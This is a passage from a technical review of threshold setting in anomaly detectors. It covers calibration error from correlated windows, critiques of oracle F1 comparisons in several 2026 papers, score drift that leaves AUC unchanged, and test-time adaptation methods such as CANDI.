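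Successive windows of a stream share most of their readings, so their scores are nearly equal and the true errors are larger than in the table. If 100 window scores carry as much information as 10 independent ones, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% rises from 37% to 90%, and the chance that it exceeds 5% rises from 0.6% to 60%. A day of one-minute readings from a pump may give over 1,000 windows but cover only one load and one range of temperatures. Spreading the calibration data over many days helps more than adding windows from the same day.

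Chen and Yu (2026), in *A Calibration-Referenced Protocol for Measuring Decision Stability under Reference Bank Compression*, measured this kind of error in detectors that find defects in product photographs by scoring each image's distance from a stored bank of reference features. They set thresholds from 32 images. For a 1% false-positive rate, their rule uses the largest of the 32 scores as the threshold, as in the table's first row.

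They then recalibrated an unchanged detector 200 times, each time with a different set of 32 images, and counted how many decisions changed. For comparison, they compressed the reference bank to a tenth of its size. The median recalibration changed at least as many decisions as the compression did in 35 of 36 tests on one dataset and 34 of 39 on another.

Testing only on normal data can also miss the effects of changing a detector. In one test on metal nuts, Chen and Yu found that a compressed detector made the same decision as the original on every held-out normal image, but 71 of 109 decisions changed on the test set, which also contained defects.

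### Is the threshold the bottleneck in NV-Tesseract-AD?

A low F1 can come from a bad threshold or from scores that do not separate anomalies from normal data. Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) blame the threshold in *NV-Tesseract-AD*. Their NVIDIA detector hides part of each window, reconstructs it with a diffusion model, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. Two rules, SCS and MACS, then set thresholds without labels.

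The paper describes a test set of 5,000 anomalous and 45,000 normal points. The last two columns below use those counts to convert precision and recall into numbers of points.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS, default settings | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 600 | 1,900 |
| MACS, default settings | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 400 | 1,140 |
| Oracle | 0.178 | 0.387 | 0.244 | 1,940 | 8,940 |
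| Flag every point | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 5,000 | 45,000 |

Gautam and colleagues also tried 640 settings of SCS and used labels to find one with an F1 of 0.218. This is close to the 0.244 from the oracle threshold, which they also found with labels, and much higher than the default results. They argue that the reconstruction must therefore be informative. But the small gap between the tuned and oracle results shows that a search with labels can find a good threshold. It isn't evidence that the scores are good.

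The ranking looks weak too. The best possible threshold, or oracle, gives an F1 of 0.244 on this mix, only 0.06 above the 0.18 from flagging every point. With that maximum F1, AUC can't exceed about 0.70. Replacing the default thresholds with the oracle would raise F1 by 0.08 to 0.12, but F1 would still be 0.76 below a perfect score. On three other datasets, the oracle F1 was between 0.10 and 0.22.

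This criticism assumes that 10% of the test points are anomalies. The paper also gives a rate of 1.18% for the same test, at which flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.02 and 0.244 would be a fairly good result. However, the 10% rate fits the paper's other results much better. The oracle's precision and recall imply that it flags 2.2 times as many points as there are anomalies, which would be 22% of all points at the 10% rate and 2.6% at the lower rate. Gautam and colleagues report that F1 peaks near the 80th percentile of the scores, where a threshold flags about 20% of points.

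The oracle threshold catches about three times as many anomalous points as default SCS but produces nearly five times as many false flags. Its F1 score is higher, but an operator with limited time might still prefer the default.

Gautam and colleagues have better evidence for their warning that any change to a detector can invalidate its threshold. They replaced the diffusion model's sampling method with a faster one, which changed the distribution of the errors. On a wafer-manufacturing dataset, the oracle F1 rose from 0.167 to 0.180, but the best F1 from the automatic thresholds fell from 0.109 to 0.092.

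### Achieved and oracle F1 in CRAFTIIF

CRAFTIIF, the detector that Smits proposes, calculates wavelet features for each window and scores them with five isolation forests. For each dataset, Smits recommends comparing the detector's achieved F1 with its oracle F1, the best F1 that any threshold could give. If the two are close, the threshold is fine. If the achieved F1 is much lower, the threshold is poorly chosen. If the oracle F1 is low, the scores can't separate anomalies from normal data well at any threshold.

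This diagnosis is sensible if both figures come from the same scores, labels and scoring rule, but in the paper they do not. In the table below, the last column is calculated from the share of anomalies, and the other columns are from Smits's main results.

| Dataset | Anomalous share | Achieved F1 | Achieved F1, point-adjusted | Oracle F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
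| SMD | 8.0% | 0.552 | 0.693 | 0.594 | 0.15 |
| SMAP | 37.9% | 0.295 | 0.898 | 0.530 | 0.55 |
| PSM | 32.1% | 0.336 | 0.862 | 0.423 | 0.49 |
| Daphnet | 19.1% | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.519 | 0.32 |
| Room-occupancy | 18.0% | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.074 | 0.31 |
| GutenTAG | 5.7% | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.11 |

On SMAP, the achieved F1 is little more than half the oracle F1 without point adjustment, so the threshold looks bad. Point adjustment raises the achieved F1 far above the unadjusted oracle F1, which makes the threshold look better than the best possible one. A fair comparison would adjust both figures or neither. For Daphnet, Smits does give an adjusted oracle F1 of 0.887. The achieved adjusted F1 is 0.678, so a better threshold could clearly improve it.

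On room-occupancy, Smits reports an achieved F1 of 0.666 against an oracle F1 of 0.074. Smits says achieved F1 can exceed oracle F1 because only the achieved figure includes point adjustment. But the paper later defines this F1 as the standard, unadjusted one and lists the adjusted version separately, so adjustment can't explain the gap. Another difference is that the oracle uses scores for whole windows, while the achieved F1 uses votes from overlapping windows at each time point. The oracle figures also look too low. On four of the six datasets in the table, they are below the F1 from flagging everything, which a full search over thresholds should always reach.

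Smits treats a dataset as undetectable if its oracle F1 is below 0.05, and concludes that no unsupervised method based on signal statistics could succeed on six of the 19 datasets. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Smits labels GutenTAG undetectable in the main results, with an oracle F1 of zero, although flagging everything would give 0.11. Smits also accepts that a simple check for constant readings could find the faults in GHL, another of the six.

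The paper's better evidence that thresholds matter comes from changing the threshold rule while keeping the scores the same. CRAFTIIF checks whether the test scores form two distinct groups and, if they do, puts the threshold between them. Otherwise it estimates the share of anomalies from how many scores lie far above the median. This rule gave a mean F1 of 0.228 over the 19 datasets, compared with 0.142 for a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores. It needs a large batch of test scores in advance, so it would have to be changed for live monitoring.

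The rule failed on cicids, a network traffic dataset in which 69.2% of test points are attacks. The AUC was 0.927, but F1 was below 0.1. Smits attributes this to attacks in the training data. The rule itself may be another cause, because it switches off any forest whose two groups divide below the median score. If most points are anomalous and score high, the correct division is below the median, so the rule would switch off a forest that works.

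### A threshold sweep guided by labels

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry*, Dhyani and Mukherjea (2026) set a threshold by trying many values on data from IBM's cloud service. For each value, they plotted the number of false alarms and the NAB score, which rewards early detection of labelled incidents and penalises false alarms. They chose 0.9973, in a region where small changes to the threshold made little difference.

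Both plots require labels, and the paper describes no separate validation period, so the test labels seem to have guided the choice. A flat region makes the result less fragile than a single lucky peak would. But an operator without labelled incidents could not draw either plot, and so could not use this method to set a threshold.

Detection was poor even with this help. TimesNet, which had the highest NAB score, caught 6 of 18 incidents and raised 110 false alarms in about three months of data. A recurrent autoencoder caught 5 and raised 66. The paper appears to use the same threshold for every model, although that threshold produced false-positive rates from about 0.26% of normal time points for the autoencoder to 1.3% for a version of Anomaly Transformer. Comparing the models at equal false-positive rates would be fairer.

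The NAB score alone would have been a bad guide. Dhyani and Mukherjea found that one variant of the autoencoder scored nearly twice as high as the version they recommend (41 against 21), but it wrongly flagged 3,318 time points, compared with 66 for the recommended version.

### Drift that leaves AUC unchanged

A good threshold can also go out of date. In the earlier example, normal scores have a mean of 0, OOD scores have a mean of 2.326, and both have a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If a sensor ages and every score rises by 1, the threshold is only 1.326 above the new normal mean, and the false-positive rate rises to 9.2%. AUC stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change.

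| Change in all scores | AUC | FPR | TPR | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.95 | 0.04% | 16% | 78% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 1% | 50% | 34% |
| +1 | 0.95 | 9.2% | 84% | 8% |
| +2 | 0.95 | 37% | 98% | 3% |

An upward drift is easy to notice because the operator gets nine times as many false alarms. A downward drift is harder to notice because the detector raises fewer alarms and a larger share of them are correct, even though it misses 84% of the anomalies.

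AUC changes only slightly if the drift happens partway through a test. If all scores rise by 1 at the midpoint, the AUC for the whole period is 0.93, but the false-positive rate is about 5%, five times the target.

### Drift on real data

Kim, Park and Choo (2023) report much larger shifts in *When Model Meets New Normals*. They trained a simple autoencoder on WADI, a dataset from a water distribution network, and set the threshold at the 99.6th percentile of its training scores. On the test data it flagged 91,197 of 162,826 normal points, or 56% instead of the intended 0.4%. It also flagged 55% of the anomalous points, so the ranking was no better than chance. For another detector, USAD, the highest training score on WADI was 0.225, while the threshold with the best F1 on the test data was 585.8.

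The same kind of rule worked much better on SWaT. A threshold at the 99.98th percentile of the training scores flagged 0.8% of normal points, which is 39 times the intended rate but still low. F1 was 0.750, close to the oracle's 0.763. But the researchers seem to have picked these percentiles because they gave a good adjusted F1 on the test set, so an operator might have chosen a different one.

Drift can also reverse a detector's ranking of normal and anomalous items. On AnoShift, a ten-year benchmark, detectors train on data from 2006 to 2010. Deep SVDD had an AUC of 0.870 on data from 2011 to 2013, but only 0.345 on data from 2014 and 2015, where it usually scored normal items higher than anomalies. Recalibrating the threshold would restore the intended false-positive rate, but the detector would still be useless because its ranking would not change.

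### What test-time adaptation recovers

Test-time adaptation updates a detector on unlabelled data while it is in use. Kim, Park and Choo's method subtracts a moving average from each window, so that a gradual change in level does not count as an error, and keeps training the network on the test points that score below the threshold.

Both parts together raised the autoencoder's AUC from 0.832 to 0.892 on SWaT and from 0.485 to 0.624 on WADI. The largest gain, from 0.367 to 0.971, was on a single Yahoo series. On the last two years of AnoShift, AUC rose from 0.208 to 0.424, which is still worse than chance. The researchers chose most of their datasets because the data drift. On credit-card data with little drift, the AUC did not change.

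On WADI, adaptation reduced false alarms by 27%, from 102,824 to 75,076, but it also reduced correct detections by 60%, from 8,122 to 3,248. (The paper wrongly describes these changes as a 73% reduction and a 28% increase.) The comparison somewhat favours the threshold without adaptation, because that threshold was the one with the best F1 on the test labels.

A network that trains only on points below the threshold learns nothing from the normal points that drift has pushed above it. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) try to recover these points with *CANDI*, which looks for test windows that score above the threshold but resemble high-scoring normal windows from before deployment. It treats these windows as false alarms and trains a small added module on them, along with some lower-scoring windows, while the original network stays fixed.

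The *CANDI* results use thresholds set on held-out normal data, so they show the effect on decisions. Each cell gives AUC followed by F1.

| Series and intended FPR | No adaptation | Earlier method | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 0.5% | 0.827 / 0.291 | 0.891 / 0.711 | 0.889 / 0.752 |
| SMD 1-7, 0.5% | 0.883 / 0.103 | 0.901 / 0.662 | 0.922 / 0.107 |
| SMD 1-7, 5% | 0.883 / 0.724 | 0.886 / 0.723 | 0.922 / 0.725 |
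| SMD 3-2, 0.5% | 0.451 / 0.017 | 0.573 / 0.017 | 0.717 / 0.017 |

On SWaT, AUC rose by 0.06 and F1 rose from 0.291 to 0.752. On SMD 3-2, AUC rose by 0.27 but F1 did not change. On SMD 1-7 without adaptation, changing only the threshold takes F1 from 0.103 to 0.724. With the stricter threshold, CANDI has the highest AUC on this series but a far lower F1 than the earlier method.

CANDI can also misclassify anomalies as false alarms and train on them as if they were normal. On SMD 1-8, it trained on 675 of the 943 anomalies in the series, of which 497 were among the 4,332 supposed false alarms and 178 were among the lower-scoring windows. AUC still rose from 0.719 to 0.867, but a fault that lasts for weeks would give the network many more chances to learn it as normal. F1 also depended on the settings, ranging from 0.094 to 0.254 on this series across nine combinations of learning rate and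 starting value, and an operator without labels would have trouble telling which to use.

Neither method updates the threshold, although adaptation changes the scores. Kim, Mok and colleagues acknowledge that updating it may be necessary. Recalculating the threshold from recent scores, for example as the 99th percentile of the past month, would in effect preset the share of alarms at about 1%. A long fault would then gradually raise the threshold until the alarms stopped.

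Unlabelled scores alone can't show whether a slow change is drift or a developing fault. Kim, Park and Choo suggest asking people to label a small part of the new data. If an engineer checks a random sample of recent windows and confirms that 299 are normal, the highest score among those 299 can be the new threshold. It has the 95% assurance calculated earlier, provided the windows are far enough apart to be nearly independent.
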